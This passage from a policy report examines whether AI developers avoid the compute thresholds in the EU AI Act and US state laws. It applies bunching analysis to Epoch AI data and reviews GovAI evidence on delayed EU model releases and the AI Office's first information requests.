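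| Enlarging a model that is already trained | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% | States probably count the added compute as a material modification, but not the saving |
| Using much more compute when the model answers questions | Take run-time compute into account | Not counted |

The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% in a language model's performance once it used 14.4% as much compute as the initial training. The proposal was meant for the executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The states have since gone further by counting all fine-tuning compute.

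Distillation remains a more serious problem. It can give a small model much of a large model's ability, and it isn't obvious that the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models above a certain cost, but CSIS notes that legislators removed every reference to distillation from the final text. CSIS suggests they may have realised that other methods could produce small, powerful models just as well.

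Run-time compute is probably the largest gap in the thresholds. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual efficient level of run-time compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules all ignored run-time compute. The state laws also ignore it, because they count only the compute used for training and modification.

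This gap would be hard to close while keeping a compute-based threshold. A regulator has to classify a model when the developer trains or releases it, but users decide later how long it will run on each problem. The corrections for the other methods are also rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of the savings rely on experiments designed for other purposes, and the savings vary by task. A developer near the threshold could dispute any multiplier a legislature chose.

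### The leading models of late 2026

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The leading laboratories have released much stronger models since, but they disclose little about how much compute went into them.

Anthropic recently offered a partial exception. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a 5 December post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training, and many used considerably less. A commenter on the post pointed out that the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Anthropic said only "most".

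If Anthropic counts compute the way the statute does, most of this year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still need a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish transparency reports for the models below it. It nevertheless publishes system cards for its main models. Anthropic's figure matches the legal threshold of 10^26, but this is weak evidence of deliberate avoidance because 10^26 is an obvious round number.

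Training compute estimates for the largest recent models are guesses based on how many chips a company has. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train it, but finds no reliable compute estimates for recent models. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reached a similar figure for both Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The calculation assumes a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100 chips that can perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for three months, it would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

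That calculation uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic common in earlier training runs. Both kinds of operation count equally toward the thresholds. Two developers could train for the same time on the same chips and report totals that differ by a factor of two because they chose different number formats.

OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning. This fits Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that prediction was right, GPT-6 is above 10^26 FLOP. On this evidence, the drop in compute with GPT-5 looks temporary, which is another reason to doubt that OpenAI was trying to stay under a legal limit.

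### How many models are above the line?

Published counts of the models that meet the 10^26 FLOP threshold range from none to dozens. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after SB 53 became law, says that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs. This is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and even GPT-4, from 2023, was within a factor of five of the threshold. The article also says that five to eight companies fall under the law, which would be hard to explain if none of them had trained, or started to train, a model that large.

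In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's data to count three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. It found around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, which the EU would presume to be systemic-risk models but the states would ignore. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25, some without a numerical estimate, and 22 more that might have exceeded it. The list also included a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which would have added a fourth model to the CSIS count.

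Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slower scenario gave about 10 models and its faster one about 80. The projection extrapolated from past trends in investment, chips and the number of new models. It was published in May 2025, before GPT-5 reversed the usual growth in compute.

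The gap between three and thirty is partly due to models that probably exist but that outsiders cannot identify. CSIS could count only models with a published estimate, and laboratories have become more secretive. The projection might also be too high, since Anthropic's statement suggests that developers can now build leading models with less compute than the trend implied. In an August 2026 briefing on the state laws, KPMG says only that "a few companies and models" may currently meet the thresholds.

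The number of models under the state laws could be different again. Epoch AI counts each main training run once, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a run, as one model. The state laws require a new transparency report for every substantially modified frontier model, so one training run can lead to several reports.

### Dangerous models below the line

A compute threshold will sometimes miss a dangerous model. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The EU and California have responded to this problem very differently.

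In Europe, the full set of duties also applies to any smaller model that the Commission designates as systemic-risk. The AI Act lets the Commission consider the model's abilities, its size, its training data and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law.

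This makes staying just under the compute threshold less useful in Europe than in the United States. A developer that stopped a training run at 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the AI Act's heavier duties could still face them if the model proved powerful or popular. But the Commission would first have to notice the model and be able to defend designating it, and by then the model may have been on the market for months.

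California's legislators considered a weaker version but left it out of the final law. According to CSIS, a draft of SB 53 would have had the Attorney General report to the legislature if less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk. The report would have proposed how to deal with them, but the Attorney General could not have brought them under the law without new legislation.

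LawAI, a legal research institute, had warned the state's expert working group that the rules would probably include no way to update them unless someone championed one. It thought thresholds could catch models that had proved harmless and miss others that distillation or run-time compute had made powerful. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly argues that more efficient training may make compute-based definitions unsustainable.

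California is left with the Department of Technology's annual review, which can only recommend changes. If a developer released a dangerous model next spring that had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department could recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

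## Testing whether models cluster just below the compute thresholds

The case against regulatory arbitrage with GPT-5 rests on dates and commercial pressures specific to OpenAI. If many developers were reducing their training compute to avoid the rules, unusually many models might fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and unusually few just above. An outsider could look for that pattern without knowing why any particular company stopped training when it did.

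Economists call clustering just below a threshold "bunching", and they have used a standard method of measuring it to detect avoidance of tax, employment and securities rules. But the method needs many accurate observations close to the threshold, and too few AI models are near either compute threshold for it to work yet.

### How bunching analysis works

The method comes from research on income tax. Without a tax threshold, incomes should spread out smoothly, with slightly fewer people at $51,000 than at $50,000, and slightly fewer again at $52,000. If a tax rule changes at $50,000 and the number of taxpayers spikes just below it, some of them have probably adjusted either their incomes or what they report.

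*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) looked for clusters of American taxpayers at the incomes where the tax rate on an extra dollar changes. The clearest cluster was at the first such point in the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and it appeared only among self-employed people. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for this. A cluster of AI models just below 10^26 could likewise come from either arbitrage, if developers shortened their training runs, or evasion, if they understated the compute they used.

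Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, extended the method to notches, which are thresholds where a tiny step across the line raises the whole bill. Under Pakistan's income tax, a higher rate applied to all of a person's income once it passed certain limits, so a small pay rise could leave someone worse off. The compute thresholds are also notches, since one operation over the line can bring a full set of duties.

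To measure bunching, the analyst divides incomes into narrow bins and counts the people in each. The next step is to estimate how many people each bin would contain if the threshold did not exist. Kleven and Waseem fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the threshold, where people's responses may have distorted the numbers. They then extend the curve across the omitted range. The excess mass, B, is the difference between the actual and expected counts below the threshold:

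B = Σ (c_j − ĉ_j)

Here c_j is the number of people in bin j, ĉ_j is the number the curve predicts, and the sum runs from the bottom of the omitted range up to the threshold. The missing mass is the shortfall in the omitted bins above the threshold. If the curve predicts 40 people just below the threshold and 38 just above, and the actual numbers are 52 and 27, the excess is 12 and the missing mass is 11.

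A small excess does not prove that the incentive is weak. People with incomes just above each Pakistani notch could have had more money after tax and more free time by earning less. Kleven and Waseem estimated that, of the people who would have been in that income range without the notch, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed stayed there. Many seem to have misunderstood or overlooked the tax. A large AI developer has lawyers to prevent such mistakes, but it may have other reasons not to adjust its compute.

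A related test, from McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, looks for a sudden jump exactly at the threshold. It starts with a fine histogram in which no bin crosses the line, smooths the two sides separately, and compares their heights where they meet:

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

The terms f⁺ and f⁻ are the estimated densities just above and just below the line. If nobody is manipulating their position, θ should be close to zero. If developers were holding models below a compute threshold, it should be negative. Its approximate standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

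√[(24/5) × (1/f⁺ + 1/f⁻) / (n × h)]

where n is the number of observations and h is the width of the strip that the analyst uses on each side.

McCrary tried the test on elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, and on votes on bills inside the House. In the elections, the number of races did not jump significantly at the vote share where the Democrat wins, as we would expect if nobody can precisely control the vote. In the votes on bills, there was strong evidence of a jump at the point where a bill passes, because members can bargain beforehand and leaders tend to bring forward bills that will narrowly pass.

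The test can fail when laboratories manipulate compute in both directions. If one laboratory cut a run to stay below 10^26 while another extended a run past it to impress investors, the two changes would cancel out.

### Avoidance in other industries

Many French labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year. Its main estimates use the roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

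The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed at that size for two years running, against 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Garicano and colleagues compared the actual distribution with a power law, in which the number of firms falls steadily with size, and estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

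The drop was less clear in a second official data set, which measured employment differently, and it was smaller when they counted full-time equivalents instead of people. A change in how they counted employees was enough to blur the result, even though these were good administrative records, far better than anything available on AI training compute.

American securities law is a closer comparison because its thresholds also determine how much a company must disclose. Several depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies with a float of at least $75 million had to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls, while smaller ones were exempt.

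*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses float figures from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015. It found no detectable bunching before the new rules. Afterwards, the range between $66 million and $75 million held 151 more observations than the 1,121 that the smooth curve predicted, an excess of 13%. The curve predicted about 125 observations for every $1 million of float, so the excess is consistent with companies lowering their float by up to about $1.2 million to get under the $75 million threshold. Nearly all of the bunching occurred between 2003 and 2009.

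Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, examined thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They found bunching at each threshold while its rules were in force, but none before the rules began or after they ended, and none at "placebo" amounts with no legal significance. It is hard to think of an explanation other than deliberate avoidance that fits all of these findings.

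Companies near the thresholds reduced their float mainly by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. This is almost exactly what this report means by regulatory arbitrage. Other studies that Dharmapala reviews found that companies classified more shareholders as insiders, or announced bad news in the quarter when the law measured their float.

The two studies differ on how much the rules cost. Dharmapala thinks the modest bunching casts doubt on claims of a heavy burden, but Ewens and colleagues estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. Bunching is hard to interpret partly because it depends on both the cost of complying with a rule and the cost of avoiding it. Little bunching in AI could therefore mean that developers don't mind the disclosure duties, or that they mind them but value the extra training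 more.

### What Epoch AI's data show

There is no well-known bunching study of AI training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, mention that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, but do not try to measure the effect. Epoch AI's public database, which Kumar and Manning used for their forecast, would be the natural place to start.

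The mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations has numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 entries. Nine of these estimates are between 1 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, and six of those are no higher than 1.2 × 10^25. If anything, models seem to cluster just above the European threshold, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers were avoiding it.

That impression is weak evidence because the list covers only models above the threshold. If the 22 borderline models that Epoch AI kept separate had all used between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, there would be 22 models within a factor of two below the threshold and nine within a factor of two above it. That imbalance would be statistically significant and would look like bunching. If only nine of the 22 were in that range, the split would be even.

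Epoch AI also searched harder for models above the threshold than for those below it, because it was compiling a list of large models. It reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, and looked for models whose test scores matched those of models already known to exceed 10^25. In a bunching test, this difference in coverage would create a jump in the number of listed models at the threshold even if every developer had ignored the law.

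Some models' positions near the compute threshold depend on a single judgement. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2, which Inflection had put at 10^25. The adjustment is reasonable, but it moved the model from one side of the threshold to the other. Inflection-2 is also hard to classify, because the AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25. If the reported figure is exact, the model is just outside it.

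The data are even sparser around 10^26. The list has four models within a factor of two below the line (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-4.5) and one within a factor of two above it, Claude Opus 4. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be about a 19% chance of at least four of the five falling below the line. The estimates for both Claude models are speculative, Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training, and hardware evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 belongs above the line, which would leave three models below and two above.

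All of these models predate California's law, so they can't show how developers responded to it. Some might in principle reflect the earlier federal reporting rule.

### How many models a test would need

Suppose 20 models have training compute close to a threshold and, without regulation, ten would be above it and ten below. If developers shrink a quarter of the upper group to escape the rules, there would be, on average, 12.5 models below the threshold and 7.5 above.

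That is a lot of avoidance, but it would be very hard to detect. If each model had an even chance of falling on either side, the number below the threshold would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2. The shift of 2.5 models is only about 1.1 standard deviations, and researchers usually want about two before they call a result statistically significant. A standard test on these 20 models would detect the avoidance less than one time in five.

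Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that is really there. With the usual 5% significance level, that requires a shift of about 2.8 standard errors. Moving a quarter of the upper group raises the share of models below the line from 50% to 62.5%, a change of 0.125. With n models, the standard error of the share is 0.5/√n, so the test needs

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.125)² ≈ 125

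The required number rises quickly as avoidance becomes rarer or the data become less accurate:

| Share of the upper group that moves below | Average split of 20 models | Models needed with exact figures | Models needed if a quarter of estimates are on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 15 to 5 | About 30 | About 125 |
| One quarter | 12.5 to 7.5 | About 125 | About 500 |
| One tenth | 11 to 9 | About 780 | About 3,100 |

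These totals include only models near the threshold, because a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is no evidence of whether another developer stopped at 9 × 10^25.

McCrary's density test would do no better. With ten models in the strip on each side, its standard error would be about 1, while moving a quarter of the upper group below the line would change θ by only about 0.5 if the models were spread evenly through the strip. The result would be clearer if they all clustered right against the line. But the standard error formula isn't designed for 20 observations, and even the small samples in McCrary's simulations had 1,000.

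More models will be released, but probably too few for a reliable test. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have released 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. That would leave roughly 85 between the two thresholds. If those were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 25 would be within a factor of two above the European threshold. Adding a similar number within a factor of two below it gives about 50 models, including many that predate the rules. Even with perfect compute figures, 50 models would give less than an even chance of detecting the shift in the example.

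An even split is roughly the right assumption only for models well below the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that between 2017 and 2023, models ten times larger received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total, which implies similar numbers of models at each scale. Near the frontier, the number of models must fall as scale increases, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs. A threshold there will have more models below it than above it for reasons unrelated to law, and the analyst must use the same small sample to estimate how quickly the number falls.

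The models are also not independent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If one of them decided to keep its models below a threshold, that decision could affect five or six data points. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that standard methods can find bunching too often when a person's or organisation's position in one year depends on its position the year before. Ideally, the 125 models in the calculation would reflect closer to 125 separate decisions.

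### Why more models would not be enough

The largest remaining problem is measurement error. Kleven and Waseem used tax records because, they warn, ordinary survey data often contain too much error to reveal bunching. Epoch AI classes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. A developer avoiding the European threshold might stop at 9 × 10^24, 10% below it, and the typical error in a benchmark-based estimate could easily place that model above the threshold.

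Random error would blur any bunching, but inferring compute from benchmark scores could erase it. Suppose a developer stays below 10^26 by training more efficiently and still produces an excellent model. Epoch AI's method would tend to overestimate the model's compute because it scores well, perhaps putting it above the threshold. The data would therefore be most likely to miss the companies that were most successful at using efficient training to avoid the rules.

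Leaving out the benchmark-based estimates would create a different bias, because the remaining models would come mostly from companies that disclose their parameters, training data or hardware. Those companies may be the least inclined to avoid disclosure rules. Several leading laboratories already publish nothing about compute, and a developer could do the same to hide that it had deliberately cut training compute to stay below a threshold.

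Rapid growth in training compute makes it hard to establish what the distribution would look like without a threshold. Ewens and colleagues could compare companies' public float with figures from years when the rule did not apply, but training compute changes too quickly for a similar comparison. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year, so a typical developer would pass from half the threshold to twice the threshold in about a year. A spike below 10^26 in one year might just reflect how much compute developers were typically using at the time.

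It is also unclear when developers would have started to respond. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about 20 months before its duties for these models began. In the United States, the 10^26 threshold lapsed with the federal order and returned a year later with California's law. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so a model released this spring might reflect decisions from before California had a law. Models near 10^26 could in principle serve as a comparison group for the period when only the European rule applied, but dividing the data by date would leave a handful of models in each group.

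For these reasons, a test that found no bunching would be weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the thresholds. This problem arises even in fields with much better data. Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 manipulation tests using data from 36 published studies. In more than 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50% upward jump at the cutoff.

### Data that would make a test informative

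Kleven (2016) points out in *Bunching* that bunching studies spread in large part because governments opened their administrative records to researchers. Europe has the beginnings of such records for AI. A provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the 10^25 threshold, or when the provider knows that it will. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list need not include their training compute. The American state laws do not require developers to report compute figures.

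Notifications would cover only models above the threshold, so they might reveal a gap just above 10^25 but not the excess below it. The AI Office could get some of the missing data by requesting technical documentation, which includes training compute, for smaller general-purpose models that the open-source exception does not cover.

The figures would also have to be accurate. The 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines is much tighter than that of a benchmark-based guess but still too loose to separate 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests checking a declared total by calculating it twice, from the hardware and from the size of the model and its training data. A large discrepancy would give the regulator a reason to investigate. The study also proposes protecting whistleblowers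 and monitoring large computing clusters, which could help uncover undeclared runs.

Until such figures exist, researchers could make better use of the data Epoch AI already collects. A March 2026 copy of its database on DataHub has fields for each compute estimate's lower and upper bounds, method and confidence level. An analyst could use these to give a model, for example, a 60% chance of being below the threshold instead of assigning it firmly to one side. This would account for uncertainty in the estimates but would not enlarge the sample.

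The sample may always be small, because regulators want the thresholds to cover only a few models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold that did this well would rarely have 125 models near it.

Records of what developers planned would therefore be more useful than a larger list of finished models. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, before the main run begins. Suppose a company told the Commission it planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, then stopped at 9.5 × 10^24. Even with only this one model, the AI Office could ask for the test results and budget decisions behind the change and see whether the company stopped because the model was no longer improving or to stay below the threshold.

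## Model releases delayed or withheld in the EU

Release dates are much easier to observe than training compute, because European customers notice when a developer launches a model in the United States but not in Europe. Companies have delayed or withheld dozens of releases in the EU since 2018. Data protection law appears to explain most of these cases, and there is almost no evidence that developers were avoiding the AI Act's disclosure duties.

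### What a developer could gain by staying out

The AI Act covers only models that providers place on the EU market, so a developer that sells a systemic-risk model only outside the EU does not have to write a report on it for the AI Office. If the developer launches the model in the EU later, it can put off the report until then. Withholding or delaying an EU release mainly to avoid or postpone disclosure would be regulatory arbitrage.

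The possible gain is small, however. Offering a model through an API, the interface that lets other companies build it into their software, counts as placing it on the market, so a developer would gain nothing by holding back only the consumer app. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer that only delays its European launch must still notify the Commission while the model is in development. It also keeps its duties for models it already sells in Europe.

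A large developer that kept a model out of the EU would still have to publish risk summaries in California if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would mainly avoid the fuller report to the AI Office and the risk that officials ask questions about the model or test it.

A developer that delayed a release in the EU would lose sales there. Suppose it earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and holds back its new model there for 71 days. Most customers would probably keep paying for the old model, but losing even a tenth of EU sales during the delay would cost the developer about $78 million. That is far more than the paperwork would cost, so the delay would make sense only if the developer badly wanted to keep something in the report from the regulator.

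### The GovAI study

The best evidence on how often developers delay or withhold models in Europe comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its US release, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

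The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or roughly 41 and 26 releases. The study counts 68 cases in all, so it seems to treat a model that was late in both markets as two cases.

The researchers tentatively identify regulation as the main cause of 56 of the 68 cases. The biggest obstacle was data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. In nine cases, the main cause appears unrelated to regulation. Companies lacked computing power, did not yet support the necessary languages, or had not finished the product.

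Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. It has also released some models under licences that exclude Europeans.

Judging by Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the EU had to wait for the top-ranked model only once, and the UK never did. That model was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. For 71 days while it was top-ranked, people in the EU could not use it through Anthropic's web app, but developers there got API access at the same time as Americans.

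Delays generally became less common over the period, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. At the dataset's average of about four releases a month, there would have been about 20 in that time. If each had an 11% chance of a delay in the EU, the chance of seeing none would be 0.89^20, or about 10%. Companies probably released models faster than average in 2026, which would make it less likely that the absence of delays was due to luck.

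GovAI's researchers suggest that the companies have become more commercial, with better compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators have also clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

### Legal uncertainty or avoiding disclosure?

A company engages in arbitrage when it understands its disclosure duties and stays out of the EU to escape them, but not when it delays a launch because it cannot tell what the law requires. In the second case, it would launch if a regulator gave it a clear answer. Both kinds of company might blame "regulation", but the two motives should leave different evidence.

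| Evidence | If the law is unclear | If the developer wants to avoid AI Act disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delays become rarer as regulators explain the rules | Delays become more common once the duties begin or become enforceable |
| Type of model | Products that use the most personal data wait longest | Models above 10^25 operations wait longest |
| Sales channels | The developer may hold back an app but sell API access | The developer keeps the model out of every channel |
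| End of the delay | The developer launches after guidance or talks with a regulator | The developer launches after the duties weaken, or not at all |

Legal uncertainty fits GovAI's findings much better than the AI Act's duties for these models do. Delays became rarer even though those duties began in August 2025. Sound and video caused more release problems than text, although the Act's compute threshold is the same for both. Anthropic sold API access to Claude 3 Opus in the EU while its web app was unavailable there, more than a year before the duties began.

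The UK has data protection law similar to the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act, so the AI Act cannot directly explain why companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases there. The EU's rate was only four percentage points higher, a difference of about 15 releases. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to more aggressive enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance on how it applies to language models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, similarly argues that member states interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in contradictory ways, which leads companies to halt deployments.

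The distinction is imperfect because the GDPR also requires companies to tell people how they use personal data. A company might withhold a model to avoid disclosing where its training data came from, though this disclosure would not be about catastrophic risk.

Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in the United States in May 2024 and then began extending them to more than 100 countries, but at first left Europe out. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believed that American companies had a third motive for slowing such launches, which was to make a political point about EU regulation. If they were right, the delays were a form of lobbying rather than regulatory arbitrage.

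### What the study cannot settle

Outsiders have to infer the causes from public sources, including many statements written by the companies themselves. Explanations can also name the wrong law. In a review of several European delays by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the law cited in OpenAI's case was the AI Act, although none of its duties applied yet. OpenAI might still have been preparing for them. GovAI's researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays in their data, but a company quietly avoiding disclosure would be unlikely to say so.

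The sample also includes only four companies, all American and all with many European customers. It leaves out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers. A developer with little revenue in Europe would lose almost nothing by staying out, so the study may have missed the companies most likely to stay out.

The most serious limitation is that the data end before August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce the AI Act's model duties. The data cover ten months in which the duties applied, but a developer that disliked them could launch in Europe, do the minimum and face no fine, so it had little need to stay away. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers.

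### European access since June 2026

The most abrupt loss of access this year came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

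European customers therefore lost both models for 19 days because Anthropic was obeying an American order. A simple count of models missing from Europe would include this episode, even though European law did not cause it. GovAI's researchers think that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

Companies also restrict some powerful models to selected organisations. GovAI's examples from early 2026 are Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access to a later version, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's chosen partners did. That was a long wait for a public body that needed to understand the model's hacking abilities. But most American organisations outside the programme presumably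 had no access either, so the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic chose to avoid Europe.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, is a better test because the Commission could enforce the AI Act by then. European customers could buy it that month through Microsoft's cloud service, in regions including France and Germany. However, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that no paid version guaranteed that data would stay in the EU. A hospital or bank that must process its data in the EU might therefore have been unable to use it.

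This inconvenienced customers but was useless for avoiding disclosure, since Astra was on the EU market anyway. There was also no European approval to wait for, because the EU had no pre-release check for such models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Many paying users did have to wait during the initial rollout, but the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* attributes this to OpenAI first offering Astra only to enterprise customers on its cybersecurity platform.

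The clearest European exclusions since June involve products built on models. In July, Google extended Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's browser and accounts to carry out tasks, to more than 160 countries. It excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria without giving a reason (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). In December, Google expanded Spark's successor, Gemini Tasks, to 184 more markets, but again not to Europe. A Google vice-president said the company hoped to launch it there next. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, suggested privacy rules as the reason, but Google did not confirm this.

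The AI Act is an unlikely explanation for Spark's absence, because Spark is also unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria, where the Act is not law. Privacy law fits better, since all three countries have general data protection statutes, but so do many of the places where Google launched Spark. Google also sells other Gemini features to European subscribers, so withholding Spark would not exempt the company from the AI Act's duties for the underlying models.

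Apple has withheld its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest technology platforms, which it says would force it to give rival assistants the same access to its devices as Siri. In June, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported Apple's claim that the Commission had rejected every compromise it offered. The Commission blames Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The dispute concerns access for competitors and has little to do with safety disclosure.

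The record is less complete for Gemini 4, Meta's recent models and the Claude models released since July, and it is unclear whether all of them reached Europe on the same day as the United States. Without systematic data like GovAI's for the second half of 2026, we can say only that the best-documented absences have other plausible explanations.

### The AI Office's first information requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

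The Commission said it had contacted more than 30 companies but did not name them. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

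Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent these questions to only some of the leading developers because it was already in close contact with others.

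In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests from the EU AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report, the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered about two hacking incidents were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

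A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer. For breaches of the model duties, the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum would be $600 million for the developer in the earlier example, which has a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing.

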